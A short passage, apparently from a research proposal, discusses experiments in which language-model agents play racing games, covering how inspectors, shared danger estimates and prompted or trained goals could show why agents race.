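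If agents with a common goal held back while self-interested agents raced, even though all gave the same estimates of the danger, then shared beliefs were not enough to prevent racing. Comparing pairs with and without an inspector would help show whether agents raced because they distrusted each other or because of what they had at stake. Embedded evaluators could help show the same for real companies. To check whether beliefs mattered at all, the researchers would also need to vary the danger while keeping the goals the same.

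The models' goals would be hard to set. A prompt that tells a model to care about both companies may work only because it sounds like an instruction to be nice, so the researchers would need many wordings, none of which mentioned safety or cooperation. They could also estimate each model's apparent goals from its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with three similar games and allows for mistakes in the models' choices. It might be better to train copies of one model towards different goals. The copies would start with the same knowledge, and their goals would be less like roles assigned by a prompt.
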